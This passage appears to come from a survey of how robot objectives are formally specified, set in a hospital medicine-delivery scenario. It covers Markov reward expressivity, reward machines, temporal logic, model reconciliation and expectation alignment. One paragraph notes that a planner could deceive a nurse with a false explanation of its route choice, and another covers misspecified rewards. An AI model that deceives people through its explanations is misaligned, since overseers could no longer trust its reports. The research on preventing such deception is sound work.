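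They also used 10,000 simulated paths to calculate a range for the whole predicted path. With 99 per cent confidence, a path drawn from the method's distribution has at most a 5.31 per cent chance of leaving this range. The guarantee covers only such paths, so it would not hold for a person whose behaviour the model described badly.

The second game resembled shared control between a human and a robot. It had a single state variable, and each player's influence depended on the position. After 500 updates, or 5 seconds, the estimated value functions closely matched the true ones at positions the players had visited and stayed uncertain elsewhere. Both tests used only simulated players. These players followed a Nash equilibrium, and the experimenters drew their true costs from distributions centred on the same values as the method's starting estimates. Real people are unlikely to meet these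 conditions, and the paper leaves validation in human-robot interaction to future work.

With several state variables, more than the scale of the costs may remain unknown. *Solution Sets for Inverse Infinite-Horizon Linear-Quadratic Descriptor Differential Games* (2026) simulates a driver and an automated system turning the same steering wheel to keep a car in its lane. Restricting the form of the costs reduced the number of possible answers, but the method could still return incorrect costs that reproduced the observed behaviour.

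The answer also depends on how far ahead the observer thinks the person plans. Suppose the nurse stands still and a colleague with the cost x² + 4u² walks up, always planning 1 second ahead. The colleague's gain would be 0.231 instead of 0.5. An observer who assumed the colleague planned endlessly far ahead would conclude that they care roughly a fifth as much about the distance as they really do.

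Hafs and colleagues criticise earlier controllers, including Li's, for assuming endless planning. That assumption also requires effort to fall eventually to zero. If the nurse walked away at a steady 0.2 m/s, a robot with a gain of 0.5 would end up following 0.4 metres behind, and its total cost would grow without limit. Endless planning can also make it impossible to identify the person's cost when the task goes well, because there are no errors for the person to respond to.

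A robot may be able to help without inferring the person's cost function. Isa, Ratliff and Burden (2025) developed an algorithm that searches for the minimum of a person's cost function by observing only their actions, and tested it in experiments with people. The algorithm avoids the inverse problem but doesn't produce a description of the person's goal that someone could read or use in another task.

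### What is awkward to write

Whether the robot has the medicine is a yes-or-no fact that changes in a jump, but a differential equation of this kind describes quantities that change smoothly. The modeller could use a number that rises quickly from 0 to 1 at the handover, but would then have to explain what it means for the robot to have 0.4 of the medicine. A rule such as "the lift needs a keycard" causes the same problem, because the robot's possible movements change suddenly when it gets the card. Models that combine switching with continuous change avoid this problem.

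Choices between routes are also hard to express this way. Suppose the corridor is 1 metre to the robot's left and the lift 1 metre to its right. A cost that adds the squared distances to the two doors is lowest halfway between them, so the robot would drive to the wall in the middle. A cost based on the distance to the nearer door is correctly lowest at each door, but the value function has a sharp corner at the midpoint, where going left and going right are equally good. The derivative in the Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman equation doesn't exist there, so the simple formula for the best control doesn't cover the whole space.

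Engineers often put such choices outside the equations. In the system by Franceschi and colleagues, a person and a robot carry an object together, and either can lead. Differential games determine how hard the robot pushes, but separate fuzzy-logic rules determine who leads. Anyone checking the robot's objective has to read the rules as well as the cost function.

Instructions in words need translating into numbers. "Slow down near the nurse" could mean a limit of 0.3 m/s within 1 metre, or a weight of 11.1 on speed, and the robot would approach quite differently under each. "Wait until she has finished with the patient" depends on a yes-or-no fact that the state doesn't contain. Translating the numbers back into words is just as hard. If the nurse asks why the robot is coming so slowly, the explanation available from the model is that the robot's speed is half its distance because someone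 chose a weight of 4.

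## Choosing how to state the objective

Multiplying every cost by 10 does not change the behavior of a robot moving alone, so two different formulas can state the same goal. In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) separate a goal's form, the symbols that express it, from its meaning, which they take to be a preference over ways of behaving. On this view, a reward of 7 matters only because it helps to rank some policies above others.

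An engineer can accidentally change a goal while trying only to restate it. Suppose a robot receives a reward of 1 for a delivery, and the engineer adds a bonus of 1 whenever it moves from the store to a junction on the way. The robot can now collect more by going back and forth between the store and the junction than by delivering anything. If moving back carries a reward of -1, the extra rewards cancel out on every loop, and the best route stays the same. Abel and Ho recall a 1999 result by Ng and colleagues that generalises this. Bonuses are guaranteed to preserve the best behaviour only if each equals a number assigned to the new state minus a number assigned to the old one.

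Abel and Ho compare eleven goal languages by what they can express and what they make easy to compute. Four of them matter most for the medicine task:

| Goal language | Example | Expressive power, according to Abel and Ho |
|---|---|---|
| Goal formula, as in PDDL | The nurse has the medicine | No more than Markov reward |
| Markov reward | −1 for every minute | The standard of comparison |
| Temporal logic | No delivery until the robot has checked the label | More than Markov reward, including order in time |
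| Reward program | Code that computes a reward from everything so far | More than Markov reward, including order in time |

The first three work with dynamic programming, the family of methods that includes value iteration. For reward programs, it depends on the program.

### Tasks that no Markov reward expresses

A Markov reward depends only on the current step. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) asked which tasks such a reward can express, using three definitions of a task. A task can be a set of acceptable policies, such as every policy that never uses the lift at night. It can be a partial ordering of policies, which ranks some above others and may leave some pairs unranked. It can also be a partial ordering of trajectories, the sequences of states and actions that the robot may go through.

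A reward expresses a set of acceptable policies if those policies all have the same value from the starting state and every other policy has a lower value. It expresses an ordering of policies if their values follow that ordering. Abel and colleagues prove that under each definition there are tasks that no Markov reward can express.

One small example is enough for all three. Suppose the robot shuttles between the store and the nurse all day, and the corridor and lift work the same way in both directions. The engineer wants the robot to use a different route each way, so that it notices obstructions in both. There are two states and two actions, which give four policies:

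| Policy | From the store | From the nurse | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CL | Corridor | Lift | Yes |
| LC | Lift | Corridor | Yes |
| CC | Corridor | Corridor | No |
| LL | Lift | Lift | No |

Suppose some Markov reward made CL and LC both optimal. By the Bellman equation, an optimal policy takes a best action in every state it reaches. Since CL is optimal, the corridor is a best action at the store and the lift is a best action at the nurse. Since LC is optimal, the lift is also a best action at the store, and the corridor at the nurse. Both routes are then best in both places, so CC and LL are optimal too. Therefore, no Markov reward can make only the acceptable policies optimal. This holds for any discount factor below 1, whether or not the corridor is sometimes blocked.

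Letting CL and LC have different values doesn't help, as long as both beat CC and LL. If a policy isn't optimal, changing its action in some single state improves it. Changing CL's action in one state gives either CC or LL, which are both worse, so CL must be optimal. LC must be optimal for the same reason, so the first argument applies again.

The looser condition does help with other tasks. If the engineer objects only to using the lift both ways, a penalty for each lift ride ranks LL last. But no Markov reward can make the other three policies equally good and all better than LL.

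Orderings of trajectories have the same problem. If the corridor is clear, the value of a round trip is the reward for the outward route plus a discounted reward for the return route. The two acceptable trips together contain the same four rewards as the two unacceptable ones, so the totals are equal and the acceptable trips can't both be worth more than both unacceptable ones.

How much this matters depends on what the engineer needs. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, point out that a Markov reward can always express a task that consists of one deterministic policy. The engineer could reward the robot for using the corridor out and the lift back, which would make CL optimal but not LC. Skalse and Abate still prefer to define a task as an ordering of all policies, because a robot in a complex environment will rarely find the best policy, and the reward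 must then rank the imperfect ones correctly.

### Finding a reward, or proving there is none

Abel and colleagues also give an algorithm that finds a suitable reward if there is one. It works because the value of a policy is a weighted sum of the rewards:

V(π) = Σ ρ(s, a) R(s, a)

Here ρ(s, a) is the discounted number of times that policy π is expected to take action a in state s. The algorithm can calculate these numbers before anyone has chosen a reward. Every demand that one policy be better than another then becomes a linear inequality in the unknown rewards, and a linear program can solve them all together:

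```
maximise    ε
subject to  V(g) = V(g0)        for every acceptable policy g
            V(f) + ε <= V(g0)   for every neighbour f
```

g0 is any one of the acceptable policies. A neighbour is an unacceptable policy that differs from an acceptable one in exactly one state. If the largest possible ε is above zero, the program has found a reward. Otherwise no reward exists. In practice the rewards also need limits, such as −1 and 1, or ε could grow forever.

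The program can ignore the other unacceptable policies. A series of one-state improvements leads from any of them to an optimal policy, which must be in the acceptable set. The series has to pass through a neighbour before entering that set, and the program has already made every neighbour worse than the acceptable policies, so the starting policy must be worse too. This saves a lot of work, since 10 states and 3 actions give 59,049 policies, but an acceptable policy has at most 20 neighbours.

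The algorithm runs in polynomial time if rewards can be any number, but a version of the problem becomes NP-hard if rewards must come from a short list, such as 0 and 1.

Abel and colleagues tested how common inexpressible tasks are, mostly in environments with four states and three actions. They varied six features, including the number of states, the discount factor and the number of acceptable policies, and ran the algorithm on 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting. In nearly all settings, some sets could not be expressed by any reward function. The share that could be expressed fell as the policies in a set became more different from one another, and it was higher when acceptable policies could differ in value.

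These results show that the problem isn't limited to specially built examples, but not how often engineers will meet it. Real tasks aren't random sets of policies, and Abel and colleagues warn that the trends may be specific to their environments. The problem does affect some simple tasks, including one of their examples, "always move in the same direction" on a grid, where any of the four directions is acceptable.

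A second experiment used the algorithm to design a reward for a small grid with a goal and a fire. The agent slipped sideways 35 per cent of the time, and the two acceptable policies were extremely cautious near the fire. A standard learning method quickly found one of these policies with the designed reward, but it learned slightly different behaviour with the usual reward of +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire. A reasonable-looking reward can therefore fail to express a task that another Markov reward expresses exactly.

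A reward that works in one building may also fail in another. Suppose the robot can ring a bell as it passes ward A and ward B. Ringing at both is best, ringing at neither is worst, and ringing only at A is as good as ringing only at B. In the first building, the robot passes each ward once per round, so the reward for ringing must be the same at both wards. In the second, it passes ward B twice as often, so the reward for each ring must be about twice as large at ward A as at ward B. Each building has a suitable reward, but no single reward works in both, because the two conditions can both be met only if the reward for ringing is zero at both wards, which makes ringing no better than silence.

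Abel and colleagues prove that such cases exist. Their algorithm can search for one reward that works in every environment on a given list, but the engineer has to know which environments to include. Similarly, a reward can fail if the person who writes it misjudges how the robot's environment works.

### The reward hypothesis and its axioms

Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis, from 2004, holds that all goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a single numerical reward. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly what a preference must be like for this to be true. Their preferences compare histories, which are finite sequences of observations and actions, and lotteries over histories. A Markov reward represents a preference if and only if the preference satisfies five axioms:

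| Axiom | What it requires | A preference that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | For any two lotteries, one is better or they are equally good | A nurse cannot rank speed against privacy and isn't indifferent either |
| Transitivity | If A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C | Corridor over lift, lift over waiting, waiting over corridor |
| Independence | Mixing A and B with the same chance of C does not change which is better | A limit on the average number of patients woken per trip |
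| Continuity | If B lies between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B | No gain in speed is worth any chance of a collision |
| Temporal indifference | Putting the same step before two futures multiplies the difference between them by a factor that depends only on that step | Return by the route not used on the way out |

The first four axioms come from von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory of expected utility. They guarantee a reward, since the reward for a step can be the change in utility it brings. That reward may depend on the whole history, but adding the fifth axiom makes it Markov.

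Write t for a single step, "t, A" for t followed by A, and γ(t) for a number between 0 and 1. The temporal indifference axiom says that the agent is indifferent between two lotteries:

1/(1 + γ(t)) · (t, A) + γ(t)/(1 + γ(t)) · B ∼ 1/(1 + γ(t)) · (t, B) + γ(t)/(1 + γ(t)) · A

If γ(t) is 1, each lottery is a coin toss between two futures, and the agent doesn't mind which one the extra step delays. In terms of utilities, the axiom becomes u(t, A) − u(t, B) = γ(t)[u(A) − u(B)]. The extra step can shrink or remove the difference in utility between two futures, but it can't reverse it.

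The shuttle task requires such a reversal. Let A be returning by the lift and B returning by the corridor. A is better after going out by the corridor, but B is better after going out by the lift. Since γ(t) is never negative, u(A) − u(B) would have to be both positive and negative. Bowling and colleagues trace Abel and colleagues' two-state example to this axiom.

Bowling and colleagues let the discount vary from step to step, which makes their rewards more flexible than those of a standard MDP. The medicine task with a 2-minute deadline needed a clock when the discount was fixed, but now the engineer can set γ to 0 for a failed corridor attempt, so that nothing after it counts. A 5-minute deadline still breaks the axiom. After one failed attempt, the medicine can still arrive in time by either route, but after two it will be late, so γ for a failed attempt would have to be 1 the first time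 and 0 the second.

The theorem settles the hypothesis by stating the conditions under which it holds, and a particular goal may not meet them. People's choices often violate the first four axioms, but Bowling and colleagues reply that having a goal is different from behaving rationally in pursuit of it. That reply is fair when an engineer writes the goal, but it helps less when a robot has to learn the goal from a nurse's choices, because inconsistent choices may then be the only evidence of what the goal is.

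Others accept the theorem but question its scope. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) argues that biological goals, such as an organism's survival, still challenge the hypothesis. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) applies the independence axiom only to chance in the environment, not to an agent's own random choices. An agent that values some randomness in its behaviour can then satisfy the axioms.

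### Several objectives, risk and keeping options open

Skalse and Abate studied three types of task that engineers often want, and found that Markov rewards can express almost none of the tasks in each type. They assume a fixed discount and count a task as expressed only if the reward ranks every policy correctly.

When there are several objectives, a single reward can reproduce a ranking of policies only if that ranking orders them by a weighted sum of the separate rewards. A single reward therefore can't express putting safety strictly before speed, judging a policy by its worst score, or maximising one reward while keeping another above a limit.

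Suppose the robot knows that the corridor is clear tonight, but each trip through it wakes one patient. The hospital wants the fastest average trip that wakes at most 0.5 patients on average. The best policy takes the corridor half the time and the lift half the time, for an average of 2.5 minutes. If we replace the limit with a penalty of p minutes for each patient woken, the corridor counts as 2 + p minutes and the lift as 3. The robot then always takes the corridor if p is below 1 and always takes the lift if p is above 1. If p is exactly 1, every mixture of the two is equally good, including waking a patient on every trip, so no penalty makes the hospital's preferred policy the only best one.

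The second type of task involves risk. An engineer may prefer a certain reward of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble is worth 5.5 on average. Economists represent this preference by applying a curved utility function to the total reward, so that each extra unit adds less utility. Skalse and Abate prove that no second Markov reward can reproduce the effect of this curve if the discount factor is at least 0.5. Under that condition, if two rewards rank all trajectories in the same order, one total is a rescaled and shifted version of the other. Their proof covers every trajectory that one could write down, including those that are impossible in a given building. If only the possible trajectories count, a second reward can sometimes reproduce the curve's effect, but the engineer has to know the building in detail and the reward may fail elsewhere.

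A varying discount can also express more objectives than a fixed one. Suppose a robot's first delivery is worth 1/2, its second 1/4, its third 1/8 and so on. The robot then prefers one certain delivery, worth 0.5, to an even chance of three or none, worth about 0.44. The engineer can get exactly these values by giving each delivery a reward of 1/2 and halving all later rewards after each delivery. A fixed discount would also shrink later rewards with every idle minute.

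The third type, which Skalse and Abate call modal tasks, concerns what the robot could do as well as what it does. Their example is "you should always be able to return to the start state". Suppose a door locks behind the robot in one building but not in another. Going through it should be penalized only in the first building, but a reward that depends only on the state and action is the same in both. A suitable reward exists for each building, but no single reward works in both.

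Skalse and Abate object that writing a separate reward for each building requires detailed knowledge of the environment, which defeats the purpose of learning in an unknown one. The objection is weaker for a robot that already has a task model, because a short program can use the model's transition probabilities to find which states allow a return to the store and then calculate the right reward for each building.

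### Reward machines

Hospitals often care about the order of events. Suppose the robot must fetch the medicine, then have the label checked, then deliver it. If the state contains only the robot's location, a Markov reward for reaching the nurse can't depend on whether the label was checked.

A reward machine adds the missing memory. It has a finite set of states, a starting state, a rule for moving between them when certain events happen, and a reward for each move. This machine covers the medicine task:

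| Machine state | Event | Next machine state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing done | Robot fetches medicine | Fetched | 0 |
| Fetched | Scanner checks label | Checked | 0 |
| Fetched | Robot reaches nurse | Failed | 0 |
| Checked | Robot reaches nurse | Done | 1 |

Any other event leaves the machine's state unchanged. The robot plans or learns using pairs of its location and the machine state. Arriving at the nurse in the state "fetched" earns 0 and ends the task, while arriving in the state "checked" earns 1. The reward depends only on the current pair and the next one, so it is Markov again. With 20 locations and three machine states in which the task is still running, the robot must consider 60 pairs instead of 20 locations.

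*Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (Krug and Neider, 2026) uses a task of the same shape, in which a robot visits two offices in order and returns to its starting point for rewards of 1, 2 and 10. Pairs of environment state and machine state form an ordinary MDP, so standard learning methods are still guaranteed to find the best policy. Krug and Neider object that reward machines require someone to write a labelling function, the code that detects events such as "label checked", for every environment and task. Their version instead puts conditions on the environment's state, such as a range of coordinates, directly into the machine. The state then has to contain the relevant information, so the machine can't use whether the scanner accepted the label unless the state shows it.

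*On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics* (Gómez Ruiz, Dang and Donzé, 2026) defines events by formulas about continuous measurements over time. For the medicine robot, an event could be "the speed has stayed below 0.3 m/s for the last 2 seconds".

An algorithm can also learn the machine from the rewards that a robot receives, but noise makes this harder. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (Corazza, Gavran and Neider, 2025) explains that ordinary methods either find no machine that fits the data or build a huge one that fits the noise. The paper's own method avoids both problems by attaching a distribution of rewards to each move, provided that the noise has a known limit and doesn't hide the differences between rewards.

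### Temporal logic and its limits

An engineer can also state the order of events as a formula. Linear temporal logic, or LTL, adds words such as "eventually", "always" and "until" to ordinary logic. The medicine task becomes:

```
(eventually delivered)
and (not delivered until checked)
and (not checked until fetched)
```

A temporal logic formula specifies what must happen, while a reward machine defines the reward for each step. A trajectory either satisfies the formula or doesn't, so the robot maximises the probability of satisfying it. The formula is easier to read, but Gómez Ruiz and colleagues note that translating temporal logic into a reward machine typically produces a large one in which the original task is hard to recognise.

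*Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) ranks LTL above reward machines in expressive power because LTL can describe endless behaviour, such as visiting every ward again and again. Reward machines match the expressive power of regular expressions, which describe finite sequences. The ranking doesn't hold in every respect, though. A machine with two states can distinguish odd steps from even ones, but LTL can't express the requirement that something must hold at every second step and may or may not hold in between.

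Regular patterns can't express tasks that require unlimited counting. Suppose the robot must bring back exactly as many empty vials as it took out full ones, with no upper limit. A machine with ten states can't express this, because at least two different numbers of full vials would leave it in the same state, and it would then reward the same number of returns in both cases. Adding states only raises the number of vials at which this happens.

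*Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language* (Donnelly, Ferrando and Belardinelli, 2025) removes the limit by letting the machine store numbers in variables. One task in the paper requires one action if a count is below M and another otherwise. A standard reward machine needs a separate branch for each count up to M, but the paper's specification is the same length for every M.

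The experimenters tested the method on a grid of letters, where an agent read a number N from 1 to 10 and later had to visit one letter N times. The agent learned the task for every N. An earlier method with counters failed when N was above 3, but only because the experimenters had defined its events up to 3, a limit they describe as arbitrary. The comparison therefore shows how much an engineer has to write in advance, not which method learns better. For values of N that both methods could handle, one version of the earlier method learned faster.

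In another test, with N fixed at 1, the experimenters compared the method with an older one that hid the machine's state from the agent. Without this information, the agent didn't learn the task reliably, because the same move sometimes earned a reward and sometimes a penalty. The agent therefore has to see the extra memory.

### What a larger state can repair

Defenders of Markov reward can reply that these failures come from a poor choice of state, and that augmenting the state fixes them, as it did for deadlines. For the shuttle task, the state only needs to include the outward route. The state "at the nurse" splits into "at the nurse, came by corridor" and "at the nurse, came by lift", and the robot earns 1 when it arrives back at the store by the other route. Only policies that change routes are then optimal. A reward machine adds the same memory in a more organised way.

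The reply is correct for preferences that violate only temporal indifference, but it doesn't address the question Abel and colleagues asked, which was what a reward can express when the states are fixed. If the engineer can redesign the states, the goal is expressed partly by the reward and partly by the choice of what to remember.

The number of extra states depends on the task. Three steps in a fixed order turned 20 locations into 60 states. If the robot has to visit 10 patients in any order, it must remember which ones it has seen. There are 1,024 possible combinations, so the 20 locations become 20,480 states. The vial task with at most 30 vials needs a count from 0 to 30 while the robot takes them out and another while it brings them back, which gives 1,240 states. Donnelly and colleagues' variables shorten the description but don't reduce the number of states. Without an upper limit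 on the number of vials, the number of states can be infinite, and the usual guarantees for learning with a table of values no longer apply.

Memory can't fix a preference that violates independence. The limit on waking patients applies to the average over all possible trips, so remembering what happened on one trip doesn't make a single penalty equivalent to that limit.

Penalties for variance are a less obvious case. Bowling and colleagues describe an agent that receives 0 or 1 at random and then chooses between 0 and 1. If the penalty for variance is high enough, the agent should choose the opposite of what it received, so that the total is always 1. They attribute the difficulty to temporal indifference and say that a larger state overcomes it. If the state includes the first number, a Markov reward can produce this policy, but it still can't represent the whole preference. With a penalty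 of three times the variance, a certain 1 is better than a certain 0. But if each is mixed with an equal chance of 0, the certain 1 becomes a coin toss that scores 0.5 − 0.75 = −0.25, while the certain 0 still scores 0. The order reverses, so the preference also breaks independence.

Another remedy is to use several rewards and set a minimum for each. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (Miura, 2023) solves the two-state example this way without adding states. In the shuttle task with a clear corridor and a discount factor of 0.9, suppose each lift ride earns 1 in the first reward and −1 in the second. Requiring a discounted total of at least 2 for the first reward and at least −8 for the second keeps the discounted number of lift rides between 2 and 8. LC (about 5.3) and CL (about 4.7) fall within this range, while LL (10) and CC (0) fall outside it.

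Miura proves that this works for any set of acceptable deterministic policies, as long as no acceptable policy produces exactly the same behaviour as an unacceptable one. It never requires more rewards than there are unacceptable policies. But the guarantee covers only the policies on the engineer's list. For example, a robot that tossed a coin before every trip would score 5 and pass, although it would use the same route both ways half the time.

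## Modelling what the human expects of the AI

A reward can rank behaviours exactly as its author intended and still lead to the wrong behaviour, because the author chose it based on beliefs about the robot that may be wrong. Those beliefs also determine which of the robot's choices look like mistakes. To predict either problem, an engineer needs a second formal task model that represents what the person believes about the robot and its task.

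### The six models

Zahedi and colleagues classify task models by who holds them and what they describe. They count six, although their text describes seven, which are the true task and three pairs:

| Model | Example in the medicine task |
|---|---|
| The true task | An attempt at the corridor succeeds half the time, and the nurse's keycard has expired |
| The robot's model of itself | It can take the corridor or the lift, and it wants the shortest average trip |
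| The nurse's model of herself | She can open the store with her keycard |
| The robot's model of the nurse | She thinks she can open the store |
| The nurse's model of the robot | It expects to get through the corridor 90 per cent of the time |
| The robot's view of the whole task | The nurse can't open the store |
| The nurse's view of the whole task | An attempt at the corridor succeeds 90 per cent of the time |

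Neither party has direct access to the true task. Each party's view of the whole task includes its model of itself, what it thinks is true of the other, and any further facts. The robot therefore has two entries about the nurse, what it thinks is true of her and what it thinks she believes about herself, and these can disagree. It needs both to avoid relying on her keycard and still predict that she will try to use it.

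The nurse's two entries can also disagree. She might know that the corridor is often blocked but think that the robot's map is out of date. Telling her about the corridor would then add nothing, and she would need to hear that the robot already knows it is often blocked. In the examples below, she believes the 90 per cent herself and assumes that the robot does too.

Zahedi and colleagues distinguish two ways a robot can use these models. It can change the nurse's model by communicating, for instance by explaining why it took the lift, or it can follow her model and take the corridor because she expects it to. In the medicine task, following her model would add an average of one minute per trip.

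### Explaining the lift

The nurse expects the corridor to take about 2.2 minutes on average, so she thinks a robot that takes the 3-minute lift is wasting about 47 seconds. The robot expects the corridor to take 4 minutes. They disagree only about the probability of getting through, but that is enough to make the robot's correct decision look like a mistake to her.

The lift looks faster to her as soon as her probability that an attempt succeeds falls below 2/3, so she can change her mind without accepting the robot's number. Truthfully telling her that more than a third of attempts fail would be enough.

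*Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) defines an explanation as a set of edits to the human's version of the robot's model, each of which brings one detail into line with the robot's actual model. The plan being explained is optimal in the robot's model, and the explanation is complete if the plan is also optimal in the edited model.

One example is a Fetch, a wheeled robot with an arm, which must tuck in its arm and crouch before it moves or it may topple over. A person who doesn't know this expects the robot to pick up a block, move and put the block down, so tucking the arm looks pointless to them. Adding "moving requires a tucked arm" to the person's model makes the robot's plan optimal in that model.

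A complete explanation can stop working when the person learns something else. Suppose the nurse also thinks that each corridor attempt takes 4 minutes. The corridor then takes 4.4 minutes on average in her model, so the lift looks right and needs no explanation. If she later times an attempt at 2 minutes, the average drops to 2.2 and the lift looks wrong. If the robot had told her at the start that only half the attempts succeed, the lift would have looked right both before and after she timed the attempt. Chakraborti and colleagues call an explanation monotonic if no further correction can undo it.

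They tested these definitions on standard planning problems, creating each human model by randomly deleting preconditions and effects from the robot's model. In a block-stacking domain with 10 differences between the models, the shortest complete explanations needed 2 or 3 edits and the shortest monotonic ones 3 to 5. In a logistics domain with 5 differences, both kinds needed 4 or 5 edits, so they left out at most one difference. Finding a short explanation can be slow because the search may have to consider every subset of the differences. On one block-stacking problem, it took 18 seconds with 3 differences and almost two hours with 10. The tests involved no people, so they don't measure whether the explanations would convince anyone.

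### Which edits a formalism allows

Chakraborti and colleagues write both models in PDDL. An edit can add or remove a starting fact, a goal fact, a precondition or an effect, or change the cost of an action. It can't change a probability from 0.9 to 0.5, because neither model contains probabilities. The robot can therefore describe the corridor to the nurse only as "blocked" or "clear". Saying "blocked" would make the lift look like the right choice to her, but the corridor is clear half the time, and the definition allows this edit only if the robot's own model lists the corridor as blocked.

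Costs partly solve this problem. If the engineer has entered the corridor's average time, the robot can tell the nurse that the corridor takes 4 minutes. The lift then looks like the right choice, but she may object that she walked through the corridor in 2 minutes yesterday.

*Model-Free Model Reconciliation* (Sreedharan, Olmo and colleagues, 2019) gives a version for MDPs. The two models may differ in their transition probabilities, rewards, discount factors and starting probabilities, and an explanation changes some of these in the human's model to match the robot's. For the nurse, one edit is enough, which changes the chances of success and failure in the corridor from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.5 and 0.5. She only needs to know that more than a third of attempts fail, but an edit must give exact probabilities, so the robot has to reveal more than that.

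The paper also separates explaining a policy from explaining behaviour. A robot that explains its whole policy may have to justify actions for situations that hardly ever arise. If it is explaining one trip, it only has to make that trip unsurprising, meaning that the trip has more than a small probability under some policy that is optimal in the person's updated model.

Since a person may not have an MDP in mind, Sreedharan and colleagues tried to predict the effect of explanations without assuming one. They asked 45 people online to watch a warehouse robot and mark the moves they found inexplicable, while giving them one fact at a time. After dropping seven people who found nothing odd even before the first fact, they trained a simple decision tree on the other 38 people's answers. It predicted their judgements with a cross-validation score of 0.935. It also predicted that one message,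 that fragile boxes need inspection at a certain station, would justify the robot's detour there. People could infer from the message that this box must be fragile. The method therefore found a shorter explanation than the formal definition would have given, but it works only for people who start with similar knowledge.

*The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) describes model reconciliation as "agnostic to the actual representation". This is true of the general idea, but the formalism determines which edits are available and therefore what the robot can tell the nurse.

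The usual definition also makes strong assumptions. Vasileiou, Yeoh and colleagues (2024), in *On Generating Monolithic and Model Reconciling Explanations in Probabilistic Scenarios*, list three: the robot's model is correct, the robot has an approximation of the human's model, and both models are deterministic. They relax the third by giving each statement in the human's model a weight. The probability of a possible world is proportional to the exponential of the total weight of the statements that are true in it. If "the corridor is clear" is the only statement, a weight of about 2.2 gives it a probability of 0.9. A good explanation makes the statement being explained more probable and conflicts as little as possible with what the person already believes. This method can represent how sure the nurse is that the corridor is clear, but it does not provide the comparison of average times.

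*On Model Reconciliation* (2022) drops the second assumption. The robot starts without the human's model and learns about it from the human's replies in a dialogue. Both models are logic programs, and the human's must approximate the robot's so that the two can understand each other.

Chakraborti and colleagues also assume that the person plans as well as the robot does. The nurse might hear "half the time" and reason that the trip takes 2 minutes or 4, so 3 on average, the same as the lift, forgetting that the second attempt can fail too. Correcting her model can't fix this, because her model is already right and the error is in her calculation.

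The mathematics doesn't require an explanation to be true. Falsely telling the nurse that only one attempt in ten succeeds would justify the lift even better. Chakraborti and colleagues prevent this by requiring every edit to match the robot's model, and they point out that without this rule a planner could deceive people. The robot can still pass on any mistakes in its own model.

An explanation can also tell people how to get the behaviour they expected. *Investigating the Applications of Model Reasoning for Human-Aware AI Systems* (Caglar, 2025) combines model reconciliation with "excuses", changes that would make the person's expected plan optimal. For example, the nurse could be told that the robot would use the corridor if staff kept it clear for more than two thirds of attempts. In a study with 90 participants, Caglar compared explanations, excuses and the combination. The groups'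 ratings differed significantly only on clarity and on how well people could act on the response.

### A reward chosen for a different robot

Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024), in *Expectation Alignment*, apply the same idea to rewards. They assume that a person expects certain behaviour and picks a reward that would produce it if the robot worked as the person thinks. The person's model and the robot's have the same states and starting state but may differ in their actions, transition probabilities and discount factors.

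An expectation is a limit on how often the robot visits certain states. It consists of a set of states, a comparison such as "at most" or "equal to", and a number between 0 and 1. The frequency is the discounted number of visits, scaled so that the frequencies of all states add up to 1. "Never enter the room of sleeping patients" sets a frequency equal to 0, and "reach the nurse" requires one above 0. Mechergui and Sreedharan use this form because it can express any preference about how often the robot should visit states, and they don't suggest that people think in such numbers.

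Suppose the nurse doesn't want the robot to keep returning to the store, where it gets in the pharmacist's way. She expects its frequency there to be at most 0.15. With a discount of 0.9 for each attempt, the frequencies are:

| Policy | In the nurse's model | In the robot's model |
|---|---|---|
| Always try the corridor | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| Take the lift | 0.10 | 0.10 |

She also wants to keep the lift free for visitors, so she gives a reward of 1 for a delivery and a penalty of 0.5 for using the lift. In her model, the corridor is worth 0.99 and the lift 0.5, so she predicts the robot will take the corridor and meet her expectation. Mechergui and Sreedharan call such a reward function human-sufficient, because every policy she thinks the robot might choose satisfies all her expectations in her model.

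In the robot's model, the corridor is worth 0.91, still more than the lift, but its frequency at the store is 0.18. The reward is therefore misspecified, since a human-sufficient reward is defined as misspecified if at least one policy that is optimal in the robot's model breaks at least one of the person's expectations in that model. The nurse turned her wishes into a reward correctly but was wrong about the corridor.

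A reward without the penalty would work here. The lift is then worth 1 in both models and the corridor is worth less, so the robot takes the lift and meets the human's expectation in both.

Sometimes there is no such reward. Mechergui and Sreedharan prove this with a robot that can press one of two switches. The right switch leads to a safe end state and the left to an unsafe one, and the robot can do nothing more after reaching either. The person wants the robot to reach the safe state and never the unsafe one, but mistakenly believes that the left switch leads to safety.

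The reward depends on the state and the action, so the only rewards that matter are those for pressing left and pressing right. The person will accept a reward only if pressing left earns more than pressing right. Otherwise pressing right would be optimal, and in the person's model that leads to the unsafe state. But then the robot presses left and ends up in the unsafe state, so no reward is correct in both models.

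This proof depends on rewarding the press rather than its result. If the person could attach a reward of 1 to the safe state itself, the robot would press right, and the reward would be correct in both models. Rewarding results is a good precaution, but it doesn't always help. Suppose the nurse wants the robot to end its round at ward B on between 20 and 40 per cent of rounds and at the desk on the rest. One route ends at ward B 30 per cent of the time. She thinks the other always ends at the desk, but it always ends at ward B. The robot takes the first route in her model only if ward B earns more than the desk, and in its own model only if the desk earns more. No reward for the two end points can therefore make it take the first route in both models.

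This is similar to the tasks that no single reward can express in every building, but here the difference is between two people's models of the same building. Mechergui and Sreedharan conclude that a robot shouldn't always follow inverse reward design in looking for the person's one true reward. The expectations carry over from one model to the other even when the reward doesn't.

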